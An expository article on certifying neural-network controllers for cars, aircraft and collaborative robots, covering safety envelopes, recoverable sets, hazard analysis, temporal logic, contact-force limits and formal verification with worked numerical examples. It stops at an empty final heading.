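# Certifying learned controllers: safety envelopes, fixed pass marks and scenario-based testing

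## Learned controllers and what a safety certificate claims

A learned controller is a trained model, usually a neural network, that takes measurements of a physical system, such as a car, aircraft, drone or robot arm, and sends commands to it. Certifying a controller means stating, with evidence, that it will keep the system within specified safety limits under specified conditions. Aviation engineers have made such statements for decades about software that people wrote line by line. But in its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the US Federal Aviation Administration acknowledged that the industry had no method for assuring the safety of trained models.

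### A car, a brake and a stopped lorry

For example, a neural network might control the brakes of a car driving towards a stationary lorry. The car, including its tyres, its brakes and their grip on the road, is the plant, the physical system under control. Its state is the information needed to predict what it will do next, here mainly its speed and the gap to the lorry. Many times a second, the controller takes in camera images and wheel speeds and issues a new command, the brake pressure. Braking changes the gap and the speed, and therefore the next camera image, so the controller and plant form a closed loop.

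Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, give the general form:

$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, w_k), \qquad y_k = h(x_k, v_k), \qquad u_k = \pi(y_k)$$

Here $x_k$ is the state at time step $k$, $u_k$ the command, $w_k$ a disturbance such as a patch of gravel, and $y_k$ the measurement, which includes sensor noise $v_k$. The function $f$ describes how the plant moves, $h$ describes the sensors, and $\pi$ is the controller, also called the policy. The safety limits are written as an inequality, $g(x_k, u_k) \le 0$, that must hold at every step. For the car, this means the gap must stay greater than zero. Certification is hard because engineers don't know $f$ exactly and, when $\pi$ is a trained network, can't work out what it does by reading it.

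The physics of stopping is simple by comparison. A car of mass $m$ at speed $v$ carries kinetic energy $\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$, and the brakes have to turn all of it into heat. On a level road the tyres can supply a braking force of at most $\mu m g$, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient and $g$ is 9.81 m/s². Setting the work done over a distance $d$ equal to the energy gives $\mu m g d = \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$. The mass cancels, which leaves

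$$d = \frac{v^2}{2 \mu g}$$

On a good dry road, with a friction coefficient of 0.9, the car needs 12.7 m to stop from 15 m/s (54 km/h) and 51 m from 30 m/s (108 km/h). Doubling the speed quadruples both the stopping distance and the kinetic energy. For a 1,500 kg car, the energy rises from 169 to 675 kilojoules.

A car travelling at 30 m/s and 40 m from a lorry has not crashed yet, but it will hit the lorry whatever the controller does next. Schoellig and colleagues note that a system can satisfy its constraints now and still be in a state from which it cannot avoid violating them later. A useful safety limit therefore has to exclude those states as well as the crash itself, so that the car stays in its recoverable set, the states from which it can still stop in time.

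The same mistake also does more harm at higher speed. Suppose a car has just enough room to stop for a lorry, but the network brakes 0.2 seconds too late. From 15 m/s, the car is 3 m short of the distance it needs and hits the lorry at 7.3 m/s. From 30 m/s, it is 6 m short and hits the lorry at 10.3 m/s, with twice the energy. High-energy conditions are those near the physical limits of speed, force or acceleration, where errors do more harm and leave less time to recover.

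### From requirement to code, and where the trail stops

An engineer could write a braking controller by hand from the formula alone. The controller would compute $v^2/2\mu g$, add a margin, and brake fully once the gap falls below the sum. The formula comes from the requirement that the car stop short of the obstacle, and the few lines of code come from the formula, so a reviewer can trace any line back to the reason for it.

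Engineers train a learned controller instead of writing those lines by hand. In imitation learning, they collect pairs of situations and commands from an expert, such as a careful driver, and fit the network to reproduce them. In reinforcement learning, the network tries out commands, mostly in a simulator, and an algorithm adjusts its weights (the numbers inside it) to raise a reward, for instance progress along the road minus a penalty for each collision. The trained network may well brake at about the distance the formula gives, but it does not contain the formula. Schoellig and colleagues tabulate what each family of methods guarantees about the closed loop, and they enter "none intrinsic" for reinforcement learning that uses no model of the plant.

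This conflicts with how aviation certifies software. Designers start with requirements for the whole aircraft, derive requirements for each system and then for each item of software or hardware, and show at every level that the lower requirements cover the higher ones. For a learned item, the FAA writes, "those links are broken". The lowest level of requirement would be the trained network itself, thousands of weights used in basic arithmetic, and no designer can trace a weight to a higher requirement. Testers of ordinary avionics code also measure which parts of the program their tests have exercised, but in a network nearly every input exercises every neuron to some degree, so a few inputs can reach full coverage and show very little. Failure analysis, in which engineers list how each part might go wrong and with what effect, is also harder, because it depends on somebody being able to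 identify the wrong behaviour beforehand.

US rules for aircraft equipment require that a system perform its intended function and that the designer mitigate any failures to an acceptable level. They do not specify how the software must be developed. The FAA expects these rules to work for trained models too, but it considers the existing guidance on showing compliance inadequate. In a separate research plan, the FAA judged low-level traceability and repeatable testing to be inappropriate or infeasible for many AI technologies. Its European counterpart, EASA, has responded with "learning assurance", a W-shaped development process meant to cover the learning as well as the finished product.

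A second difficulty is sensitivity. Training fits the network to its examples but does not by itself firmly limit how much the output can change when an example is slightly altered. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in a hypothetical aircraft system at design assurance level A (DAL A), the highest criticality. After touchdown, three cameras film the runway, a neural network estimates how far the aircraft has strayed from the centre line, and the flight management system steers it back. In one hazard, noise, tilt or stretching subtly distorts an image and the network returns a wrong correction. In another, a recalibrated sensor produces images that no longer resemble the training data, so a filter in front of the network discards them and the aircraft gets no correction. The paper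 rates both loss of steering and incorrect steering as catastrophic.

A network is locally robust at an input if its output stays the same under every perturbation below a stated size. Participants in the US National Science Foundation workshop behind *Science of Safe AI* (2025), which Rajeev Alur organised, considered this definition narrow because a bound on pixel changes poorly describes the disturbances that matter on a road: rain, fog and objects that people have altered.

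Paul and colleagues go further. They expect the operating conditions of such a network to be unbounded for most practical purposes, so it may always meet an ordinary input that it has never trained on and get it wrong. Requirements on the network cannot remove that possibility, so they also require the flight management system downstream to announce a failure when the three corrections disagree for ten consecutive cycles. Their safety case therefore applies to the network inside a particular aircraft, and would not hold for another aircraft with a different downstream system.

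### The flight envelope

Engineers took the word "envelope" from aircraft. The manoeuvring envelope of a large aeroplane is a region on a chart of airspeed against load factor, the ratio of lift to weight, which is 1 in level flight. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Flight maneuvering envelope* (2002), the structure has to meet the strength requirements at every combination of the two on and inside the boundary. A companion rule in the Code of Federal Regulations fixes the boundary's height. The upward limit must be at least

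$$2.1 + \frac{24{,}000}{W + 10{,}000}$$

where $W$ is the maximum take-off weight in pounds, except that it may never fall below 2.5 and need never exceed 3.8. Any aeroplane of 50,000 pounds or more comes out at 2.5. The downward limit is −1.0 up to the design cruising speed and then shrinks in a straight line to zero at the design dive speed. What matters for the later use of the word is that an envelope bounds combinations. A load factor of −1.0 is acceptable at cruising speed and unacceptable in a fast dive, much as 30 m/s is fine with 60 m of clear dry road and hopeless with 40.

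Flight envelope protection arrived when computers were placed between the pilot and the control surfaces. The software calculates the envelope's boundary and blocks or resists commands that would cross it. The Airbus A320 was the first airliner with full protection. On the Boeing 777, the crew can override the limit by applying excessive force. In 1985, the crew of a China Airlines Boeing 747 pulled out of a near-vertical dive at an estimated 5.5 g, more than twice the design limit, which damaged the tail but saved the aircraft. A hard limit would have prevented that pull, though Airbus replied that its protection would have kept the aircraft out of the dive. Protection can also act when it should not. In 2018 and 2019, erroneous activations of the MCAS system put two Boeing 737 MAX airliners into dives that killed 346 people.

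The load-factor rule lets a manufacturer use lower design limits if features of the aircraft make it impossible to exceed them in flight. So even in conventional certification, a claim about strength can depend partly on a mechanism that restricts commands.

For learned controllers, the term has widened to "safety envelope", the set of states, and sometimes commands, within which the system must stay.

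### The four parts of a certificate

A safety certificate has to name the system, the conditions, the property that will hold, and the confidence that it will hold or the assumptions it depends on. Without these details, nobody could check a claim such as "this braking controller is safe". US aviation law has a similar document, and the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, lists its contents.

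| Part | A certificate for the braking controller | Counterpart for a US aircraft type |
|---|---|---|
| System | One set of network weights, with a named camera, computer, brakes and tyres | Type design: drawings, specifications, materials, processes |
| Conditions | Level road, speed up to 30 m/s, stationary obstacle in view from 70 m | Operating limitations |
| Property | The gap stays above zero | The regulations with which the FAA records compliance |
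| Confidence or assumptions | Friction of at least 0.9; no fault in sensors or brakes | "Reasonable assurance" from flight tests |

The last row is the loosest match. The phrase comes from the flight-testing rules, which require most aircraft types to fly at least 150 hours, or 300 if the turbine engine is of a new kind, to determine whether the aircraft and its equipment are reliable.

Identifying the exact system matters more for a trained model than for most machines. Retraining the network on new road data produces a different controller, even if the car and the surrounding code stay the same. The FAA distinguishes learned AI, which is fixed once it enters service, from learning AI, which keeps changing in use. It wants each new version of a learned system to go through assurance again. That is impossible for a learning system because there is no stable version to examine, and the FAA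 treats this as a research problem.

The conditions correspond to what road-vehicle engineers call the operational design domain (ODD), the roads, weather and speeds for which they declare a system fit. With the figures in the table, the car has 70 m to stop and needs 51 m. That leaves 19 m, or 0.63 seconds at 30 m/s, for the network to detect the lorry and the brakes to build up pressure. If the friction drops to 0.6, the stopping distance becomes 76 m and the car hits the lorry even if the controller is flawless. The certificate is still true, because it assumed friction of 0.9. A claim can be correct but useless in this way whenever nobody checks its assumptions on the road. The *Science of Safe AI* workshop listed unstated or inaccurate assumptions among the causes of system failure. Paul and colleagues propose that customers, safety engineers, AI engineers and regulators jointly agree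 on the foreseeable operating conditions, at several levels of detail.

The property needs equally careful wording, because "never hits an obstacle" and "hits obstacles less often than a set rate" require different evidence. Reinforcement learning often uses a version of the second, a limit on the expected total of safety violations. Schoellig and colleagues class this as a relaxation of strict safety.

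### Evidence, and two ways to test

Engineers can support such a claim with three kinds of evidence. A proof shows mathematically that the property holds for every state and disturbance in a stated set, provided that the model of the plant is right. Runtime enforcement, also known as runtime assurance, uses a trusted monitor to override the controller before the system leaves its envelope. Testing runs the controller on chosen cases and records what happens. It requires no model of the network's internals, but it doesn't establish what happens in untried cases, so a pass gives at best statistical confidence. A safety case is the structured argument that connects the available evidence to the claim.

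Tests differ in how their cases are chosen. In a static test, the tester fixes the cases in advance, so they don't depend on the controller's actions or on earlier results. For example, the test might consist of 200 approaches to a parked lorry at listed speeds on dry asphalt, with the same pass mark for every manufacturer (a fixed benchmark threshold). The most extreme static tests play back recorded video. These tests are open-loop, because the lorry in the recording grows at the same rate whether or not the controller brakes.

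A scenario-based test starts with a described situation, such as a car coming up behind a lorry that pulls out from a side road. The tester varies the speeds, the gap and the friction, and the lorry's driver may react to the car, for example by accelerating away. Later runs can focus on the settings where earlier runs nearly ended in a crash. Static cases are easier to repeat and to compare across manufacturers, but the workshop participants called for dynamic benchmarks, arguing that traditional verification often assumes static and unrealistic surroundings.

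A distribution shift is any difference between the conditions in which a controller was trained or tested and those in which it is used. Distribution shift and high energy can occur separately, though they are easy to confuse because test programmes tend to include few high-speed tests. Driving through fog at 5 m/s is a shift for a network trained in sunshine, but it involves little energy. Driving on a dry motorway at 30 m/s is a high-energy condition even if half the training data came from motorways.

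## Writing a safety envelope as a set of permitted states

To certify the braking controller, an engineer has to turn "don't hit the lorry" into an inequality that a proof, a monitor or a test can check. The engineer starts by listing what could go wrong and ends with a formula and the numbers in it. Later proofs rely on that formula and those numbers being right, so they won't reveal a hazard missing from the list or an optimistic friction value.

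### From a loss to an unsafe command

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that treats safety as a control problem. Older methods, such as fault trees, cover accidents caused by failed parts. STPA also covers accidents in which every part works as designed. The *STPA Handbook* starts from losses, which are outcomes that stakeholders will not accept, such as a death or a wrecked vehicle. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss in some worst-case environment. Brake failure is not a hazard under this definition because it is only a possible cause of one, and driving is not a hazard because a car has to do it. In the running example, the hazard is that the car is closer to the lorry than its stopping distance. The corresponding constraint is that the car must always keep at least that distance from the lorry.

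The analyst then draws the controllers and the processes they control as feedback loops and examines each command. Thomas lists four ways a command can be unsafe and holds that the list is complete.

| What is wrong with the command | Unsafe braking by the network |
|---|---|
| Missing | It does not brake although the gap has shrunk to the stopping distance |
| Present | It brakes hard with a clear road ahead and another car close behind |
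| Mistimed | It starts braking 0.2 seconds after the gap has shrunk to the stopping distance |
| Wrong duration | It releases the brakes before the car has stopped |

Every entry names a context because whether braking is safe depends on the situation. In the first row, the context is a region of speeds and gaps, which an engineer can write as a formula. STPA supplies the form of the constraint but not the numbers. Thomas's main example is an airliner's automatic brake, and one of its constraints is that braking must start within "TBD seconds" of touchdown. Someone still has to calculate the number of seconds from the physics of the aircraft.

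### States that are already lost

The state $x$ of the car consists of its gap to the lorry, $d$, and its speed, $v$. Control engineers usually write the permitted states as a constraint set,

$$\mathcal{C} = \{x : h(x) \ge 0\},$$

where $h$ is positive inside the set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. Kim, Fradi and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Semantic Safety*, use this form for a walking robot that has to avoid falling objects, and they add a small required clearance so that touching an object counts as a violation. For the car, the simplest choice is $h(x) = d$.

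That choice still permits states from which a crash is unavoidable. A car travelling at 30 m/s one metre from the lorry has $h = 1$, but it would have to decelerate at 450 m/s², or 46 g, to stop in time. Dry tyres allow about 0.9 g.

A set is forward invariant under a given controller if every trajectory that starts in the set stays in it. No braking controller makes the set $d \ge 0$ forward invariant. The useful envelope is the recoverable set, which is the largest part of the constraint set that some controller can make forward invariant. Mathematicians call it the viability kernel.

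For the car, the recoverable set has an exact formula. Suppose that 0.5 seconds pass between the moment the lorry requires braking and the moment the brakes bite, and let $r$ be the part of that delay still to come. Then

$$h_R(d, v, r) = d - v r - \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}.$$

The second term is the distance the car covers before the brakes act, and the third is the braking distance. Once the controller commands full braking, $h_R$ stays constant because the gap shrinks at a rate $v$, and so does $vr$ during the delay and $v^2/2\mu g$ during braking. When the car comes to rest, both terms are zero and $h_R$ equals the remaining gap. The car therefore stops in time if $h_R$ was at least zero when the controller gave the command. If $h_R$ was negative, the car crashes, and gentler braking makes the crash worse.

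| Speed | Gap needed at friction 0.9 | Gap needed at friction 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 10.7 m | 13.5 m |
| 20 m/s | 32.7 m | 44.0 m |
| 30 m/s | 66.0 m | 91.5 m |

If the camera first detects the lorry at 70 m, the highest recoverable speed is 31.0 m/s on the dry road and 25.9 m/s on the slippery one.

Few systems allow such a neat solution. Kim and colleagues use a common substitute, in which the designer chooses one backup manoeuvre. A state counts as recoverable if that manoeuvre keeps the robot inside the constraint set for a fixed time and leaves it somewhere it can safely remain. For the car, the manoeuvre is full braking, which ends at a standstill. The size of the resulting set depends on the manoeuvre, and the set can leave out states from which a different manoeuvre would recover. Barrier certificates (proofs that a controller never leaves a set) and safety filters (which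 correct commands while the system runs) both build on functions like $h$.

### Requirements about time

Some requirements concern when things happen, such as "slow to 5 m/s within two seconds". Participants in the *Science of Safe AI* workshop listed temporal logics alongside safe sets among the working definitions of safety. Signal temporal logic (STL), which Oded Maler and Dejan Ničković introduced in 2004, attaches time windows to inequalities. The operator $\mathbf{G}_{[a,b]}$ means "at every moment from $a$ to $b$", and $\mathbf{F}_{[a,b]}$ means "at some moment from $a$ to $b$". The requirement

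$$\mathbf{G}_{[0,4]}(d \ge 2) \;\wedge\; \mathbf{F}_{[0,2]}(v \le 5)$$

means that the car keeps a gap of at least 2 m for four seconds and slows to 5 m/s within the first two.

STL also gives each recorded run a robustness score, which is positive if the run met the requirement and negative if it did not. An inequality scores its margin. "At every moment" takes the lowest margin in the window, "at some moment" takes the highest, and "and" takes the lower of the two scores. Suppose a car starts 30 m from the lorry at 20 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s²:

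| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed $v$ (m/s) | 20 | 12 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gap $d$ (m) | 30 | 14 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Margin $d - 2$ | 28 | 12 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Margin $5 - v$ | −15 | −7 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The first part scores 3, the lowest gap margin. The second scores 1, the highest speed margin in the first two seconds. The whole requirement scores 1, the lower of the two. If the lorry started 4 m nearer, the first part and the whole requirement would both score −1.

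A graded score is more useful to a tester than a pass or fail because it shows which runs came close to the limit. But the 1 above comes from comparing metres with metres per second, so the engineer has to scale the two for the comparison to be meaningful. The score also covers only what the formula mentions. A car that has stopped 5 m from the lorry and a car still doing 15 m/s at 5 m when the recording ends both score 3 on the gap, although the second is about to crash. Mitsch notes in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* that users of STL have to phrase predictive safety conditions carefully by hand, which here means including the stopping distance in the formula. Mitsch prefers a logic in which the engineer states only "never collide", supplies a model of the motion, and obtains the predictive condition through a proof.

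### Following another car

The lorry stands still, but most obstacles on a road have drivers. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017, extends the recoverable set to moving traffic by making assumptions about those drivers. For a car following another in the same lane, the smallest safe gap is

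$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f},$$

or zero if the result is negative. Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear car's response time. The formula allows for the worst case in which the rear car accelerates at $a$ throughout its response time and then brakes at only $b_r$, while the front car brakes as hard as $b_f$.

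In one example, both cars are travelling at 30 m/s. The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, accelerates at 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 6 m/s². The front car brakes at 8.83 m/s², the limit at a friction coefficient of 0.9. The rear car therefore needs a gap of 15 + 0.25 + 80.1 − 51.0, or about 44 m. With the same sensor readings and traffic, it needs 19 m if it can count on braking at 8.83 m/s², and 84 m if it can count on only 4 m/s².

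RSS also assumes that the front car slows no faster than $b_f$. If that car hits the back of a stationary lorry, it slows far faster, and the 44 m gap no longer guarantees that the car behind can avoid a collision. For an obstacle that is already stationary, $v_f$ is zero and the required gap rises to 95 m. This is more than the 66 m in the table above because RSS assumes weaker braking, preceded by a short period of acceleration.

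### How hard a robot may touch a person

A robot arm that shares a bench with a worker will sometimes touch the worker, so its safety envelope has to limit the contact itself. The current standard is ISO 10218-2:2025, which the British standards body, BSI, published as *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025). The committee avoided the term "collaborative robot" because only a whole application, including the tool, workpiece and program, can be validated as collaborative.

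According to Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, the new edition took over its contact limits unchanged from a 2016 specification, ISO/TS 15066. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from the German Social Accident Insurance, prints those values. A sample:

| Body region | Force when clamped | Peak pressure when clamped | Multiplier for a brief, free impact |
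|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | 110 N/cm² | none: no higher value |
| Chest | 140 N | 120–170 N/cm² | 2 |
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 190–300 N/cm² | 2 |
| Thighs and knees | 220 N | 220–250 N/cm² | 2 |

An application fails if it exceeds either the force limit or the pressure limit. The pressure limits come from a study at the University of Mainz, where researchers pressed on 29 points of the body in 100 volunteers and recorded when pressure turned into pain. Each limit is the third quartile of those results, so pain began at or below it for roughly three volunteers in four. The force limits come from a review of 180 publications and are meant to prevent even minor injury. The multiplier of 2 also comes from the literature, and DGUV considers it conservative.

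A controller cannot steer by newtons that it has not yet caused, so Zanella and colleagues show how the standard's model converts a force into a speed. The robot and the body part are two masses, $m_R$ and $m_H$, with a spring of stiffness $k$ between them for the soft tissue. At the moment of greatest compression both masses move together, and the energy in the spring is $\tfrac{1}{2} m v^2$, where $m = m_R m_H/(m_R + m_H)$ and $v$ is the speed of approach. A spring pressed with force $F$ stores $F^2/2k$. Equating the two gives

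$$v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{m k}}.$$

For example, suppose the arm has an effective mass of 10 kg, the hand 0.6 kg and the chest 40 kg. DGUV gives spring constants of 75 N/mm for the hand and 25 N/mm for the chest. Both regions tolerate 280 N in a brief impact, but the arm may approach the hand at 1.36 m/s and the chest at only 0.63 m/s. The chest can absorb three times as much energy as the hand, but it is too heavy to be knocked aside, so it receives far more energy at the same speed.

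The speed limit is a constraint on state that a monitor can enforce without any information about the network. The pressure limit also depends on the shape of the tool. DGUV advises integrators to round the edges or add padding if reducing the speed doesn't lower the pressure enough.

*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) describes the force-limiting method as mandatory since the 2025 edition, which also requires integrators to measure forces and pressures. However, the contents page of the BSI text lists the annex containing the limits as informative, meaning guidance. The limits may also change, since work on a successor to the 2016 specification began in June 2025, according to *Collaborative Safety* (2025), a project entry from the German standards institute DIN.

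### Where the claim applies and who sets the numbers

The operational design domain (ODD) completes the specification. The claim for the braking controller is then that $h(x)$ stays at or above zero if the car starts in the recoverable set and conditions stay within the ODD.

Widening the ODD shrinks the envelope. An engineer who admits wet roads with friction as low as 0.6 must compute the envelope with that value, which limits the car to 25.9 m/s at a viewing distance of 70 m. Restricting the ODD to dry roads still permits 30 m/s, but the car then cannot drive in the rain. ISO 10218-2 applies only to workplaces that admit only working adults. It excludes medical robots, consumer products and service robots that the public can approach, so the maker of a household robot cannot simply apply its contact limits to a child's hand. Kim and colleagues similarly restrict their claim to a predetermined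 list of objects whose motion the robot does not influence.

The numbers in the formulas come from different sources. A carmaker can measure braking capacity on a test track, although pads and tyres wear. Friction depends on the road and the weather, which the design team cannot control, so the team picks a lower bound and relies on the ODD to exclude conditions where friction would be lower. How other drivers will behave is partly a matter of convention. The RSS paper leaves its parameters for regulators to set, and IEEE standard 2846 of 2022 lists the kinds of assumption that developers have to consider but does not set their values. A developer who assumes strong braking gets a car that fits more easily into traffic, which is a reason for someone else to check the figure. The contact limits are better in this respect because a reader can trace each pressure value to an experiment on people,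 although the evidence is thin in places.

### How specifications fail

In September 1993 an Airbus A320 flying as Lufthansa 2904 landed at Warsaw on a wet runway. Its software allowed full braking only after detecting that the aircraft was on the ground, which required either 6.3 tons of load on the landing gear or spinning wheels. At first the gear carried too little weight, and the tyres aquaplaned. According to Thomas (2018), a set of lecture slides on the accident, the wheel brakes were blocked for 4 seconds and the thrust reversers for 9, by which time the aircraft was 1,525 m down a 2,800 m runway. Two people died and 51 were seriously injured. The software worked as specified, and Airbus later lowered the load threshold to 2 tons.

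The threshold was wrong, but it was also a stand-in for whether the aircraft was on the ground, which the aircraft could not measure directly. Load and wheel speed are only signs of it. In a related case in the *STPA Handbook*, the wheel-speed signals correctly show zero for a moment while the anti-skid system is operating, and the automatic brake wrongly registers the moving aircraft as stopped. The braking example has a similar problem with friction, which appears in the formula for $h_R$ even though the car has no instrument that measures the grip of the road 50 m ahead.

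A specification can also omit a hazard. Kim and colleagues simulated a four-legged robot approaching a clear stretch of floor under a loose ceiling fixture, and scenes in which stacked objects lost their support or knocked one another over. A safety filter that used only the objects' current positions kept the robot safe in 43.3% of runs. Their own filter also marked as occupied the space where a vision-language model predicted the objects would move, and it kept the robot safe in 99.3% of runs. Most of the first filter's failures therefore came from hazards missing from its constraint set. But the researchers chose the kinds of event in advance, and they state that their method cannot detect hazards outside that list.

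STPA reduces this risk but does not remove it. Its list of four ways a command can be unsafe may be complete, but analysts still have to think of the contexts and causes. In *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, Thomas (2023) set out to revise the last step of the method, partly so that reviewers could find gaps in the scenarios.

Finally, a limit can forbid the action that would have prevented the accident. The Warsaw aircraft needed its reversers, but a condition meant to stop them from opening in flight kept them closed. The braking example has a similar problem once the car can steer. At 30 m/s and 40 m from the lorry, a car that can only brake will hit it. A car that can steer at 0.9 g sideways, after the same half-second delay, moves 2.5 m across in 0.75 seconds. It covers 38 m of road in total, including the delay, and just clears the lorry. If the envelope caps sideways acceleration at 0.4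 g for the passengers' comfort, the same shift takes 49 m and the car hits the lorry. This calculation is optimistic about steering because it ignores the time the tyres take to build up force, and because the car ends up beside the lorry still moving sideways at 6.6 m/s, so it needs another 2.5 m of clear road to the side to straighten out. But braking distance grows with the square of speed, while swerve distance grows only in proportion to speed, so the case for allowing hard steering gets stronger as speed rises.

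An envelope based on stability can also exclude states that a successful maneuver passes through. In a study of J-turns, successful runs left the open-loop stability region, where a vehicle would settle without further correction. A monitor that enforced that region would have stopped those runs before they finished.

### Tight and loose envelopes

A tight envelope limits performance even when nothing goes wrong. Zanella and colleagues observe that a robot which stays switched off meets every contact limit. If 5-metre cars all travel at 30 m/s in a motorway lane and keep exactly the RSS gap, about 4,600 cars an hour can pass with the 19 m version, 2,200 with the 44 m version and 1,200 with the 84 m version. Mitsch notes that methods which restrict a learner to known correct actions also restrict what it can learn, and that frequent interference by a monitor is undesirable. When the network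 estimates less danger than the envelope implies, the network may be underestimating the danger or the envelope may be too strict.

Some limits, however, should be stricter than others. The *Science of Safe AI* workshop raised the need for methods that rank safety objectives when they conflict. The car would have a hard limit on the recoverable set and a soft limit on sideways acceleration, which the controller could exceed to avoid a collision. The Boeing 777's override follows the same reasoning, but the crew decides when to exceed the limit.

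For the hard limit, overestimating friction is much more dangerous than underestimating it. If the engineer assumes a friction coefficient of 0.6 and the road offers 0.9, a car travelling at 30 m/s starts braking 25 m earlier than it needs to, and passengers notice and complain. If the engineer assumes 0.9 and the road offers 0.6, the car brakes at 66 m, exactly on the boundary of its envelope, and hits the lorry at 17.3 m/s. The car's record on dry days would not have revealed the error.

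## Proving before deployment that a controller stays inside its envelope

Engineers have three main ways to prove, for a given model of the plant, that a controller stays inside its envelope. A barrier certificate is a function whose value never falls below zero along any trajectory. Reachability analysis computes the states that the closed loop can reach. Neural network verification bounds the network's output without considering the plant. Engineers often pair a barrier certificate with network verification, because the certificate reduces a question about all future behavior to one about individual commands.

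### A function that cannot fall below zero

A barrier certificate for a fixed controller is a function $B$ of the state that meets three conditions. It is at least zero wherever the system may start, it is negative everywhere outside the safety envelope, and it cannot decrease under the closed loop wherever it equals zero. A trajectory would have to take $B$ through zero to leave the envelope, and the third condition prevents this, so the proof holds for all future time.

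The engineer needs the controller, the plant's equations with bounds on the disturbances, the starting states and the unsafe states. The engineer then chooses a form for $B$, such as a polynomial or a second small neural network, fits its coefficients, and checks the conditions over all states, since a sample would not be enough. A reviewer can check the resulting formula without repeating the search for $B$, which takes the most work. No general recipe finds $B$, and a failed search does not show that the controller is unsafe.

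For the car, the physics suggests a candidate. Suppose the brakes act at once and the engineer wants to rely on a deceleration of 6 m/s². Take $B(d,v) = d - v^2/12$, with gap $d$ and speed $v$ as before. If the network commands a deceleration $a$, then

$$\frac{dB}{dt} = -v + \frac{v a}{6} = v\left(\frac{a}{6} - 1\right).$$

So $B$ cannot fall below zero if the network commands at least 6 m/s² of braking whenever the gap shrinks to $v^2/12$. The engineer only has to check the network's output along that one curve of speeds and gaps.

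### Computing where the system can go

Reachability analysis takes the same inputs but doesn't need a candidate function. The tool starts with a set of states, computes a set that contains every command the network could give in those states, and runs both through the plant's equations for one control period. It repeats this until it reaches a fixed time limit. If the resulting tube of states never touches the unsafe set, the controller is safe for that long.

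*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest results from a yearly friendly competition that runs such tools on shared problems. In the cruise-control problem, a car is following another at about 30 m/s, 79 to 100 m behind, when the leader starts to slow down. The tools must show that for the next five seconds the gap stays above 10 m plus the distance the following car covers in 1.4 seconds. All four tools showed this, taking between 0.1 and 3.2 seconds of computing.

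An exact reachable set soon becomes too complicated to store, so the tool encloses it in a simpler shape and carries the excess into the next step. On a spacecraft-docking problem, simulated runs looked stable, but the enclosure computed by the tool CORA grew too large to prove anything. Splitting the starting set into smaller pieces limits the excess but requires running the tool more times.

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability works backwards from the limits and lets the best possible controller play against the worst disturbance. With $h$ positive inside the permitted set, as before, it sets $V_0 = h$ and repeats

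$$V_{k+1}(x) = \min\Big\{h(x),\; \max_u \min_w V_k\big(f(x,u,w)\big)\Big\}.$$

$V_k(x)$ is the lowest the margin can fall over the next $k$ steps from $x$ under the best commands. As $k$ grows, the set of states where $V_k(x) \ge 0$ shrinks toward the recoverable set. In continuous time the recursion becomes a Hamilton-Jacobi partial differential equation, hence the name. To judge a particular network, the engineer replaces the maximum over $u$ with the network's command.

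The standard method stores $V$ on a grid, which grows exponentially with the number of state variables. At 100 points per variable, the car, whose state variables are gap and speed, needs 10,000 values. A system with six variables needs $10^{12}$, which is 8 terabytes at eight bytes each. The competition's quadrotor has twelve variables, so its grid would need $10^{24}$ values. Values between grid points are estimates, so a strict proof also has to bound their error.

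### Bounding a network over a region

A neural network verifier takes a trained network, a region of inputs and a condition on the output. It proves that the condition holds throughout the region, finds an input that violates it, or runs out of time. The simplest technique, interval bound propagation, is easy to do by hand.

Suppose a tiny braking network has two neurons and computes

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, v - 0.5d), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, v - 19.5), \qquad a = 2h_1 - 2h_2.$$

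The barrier curve $d = v^2/12$ passes through the box of speeds from 19 to 20 m/s and gaps from 31 to 32 m. The engineer wants to show that $a \ge 6$ everywhere in that box. At each step, the lowest and highest possible inputs determine the lowest and highest possible output.

| Quantity | Whole box | Speeds 19 to 19.5 | Speeds 19.5 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 3 to 4.5 | 3 to 4 | 3.5 to 4.5 |
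| $v - 19.5$ | −0.5 to 0.5 | −0.5 to 0 | 0 to 0.5 |
| $h_2$ | 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 |
| $a$ | 5 to 9 | 6 to 8 | 6 to 9 |

On the whole box the lower bound is 5, so the attempt fails. This is a false alarm, because the bound combines the lowest $h_1$, which occurs only at 19 m/s, with the highest $h_2$, which occurs only at 20 m/s. Splitting the box at 19.5 m/s removes the conflict, and both halves pass. To certify the controller up to 30 m/s, the engineer would cover the rest of the curve with boxes in the same way.

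Competitive tools refine this method. They carry linear bounds through the network instead of plain intervals, which preserves some of the relationships between neurons, and they split only where the bounds are too loose. Splitting makes the problem hard. Each of these neurons, known as ReLUs, is either off or passes its input on, so 300 of them allow up to $2^{300}$ combinations, and the general problem is NP-complete. Bounds settle most neurons without a split, and the rest determine the running time.

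### ACAS Xu

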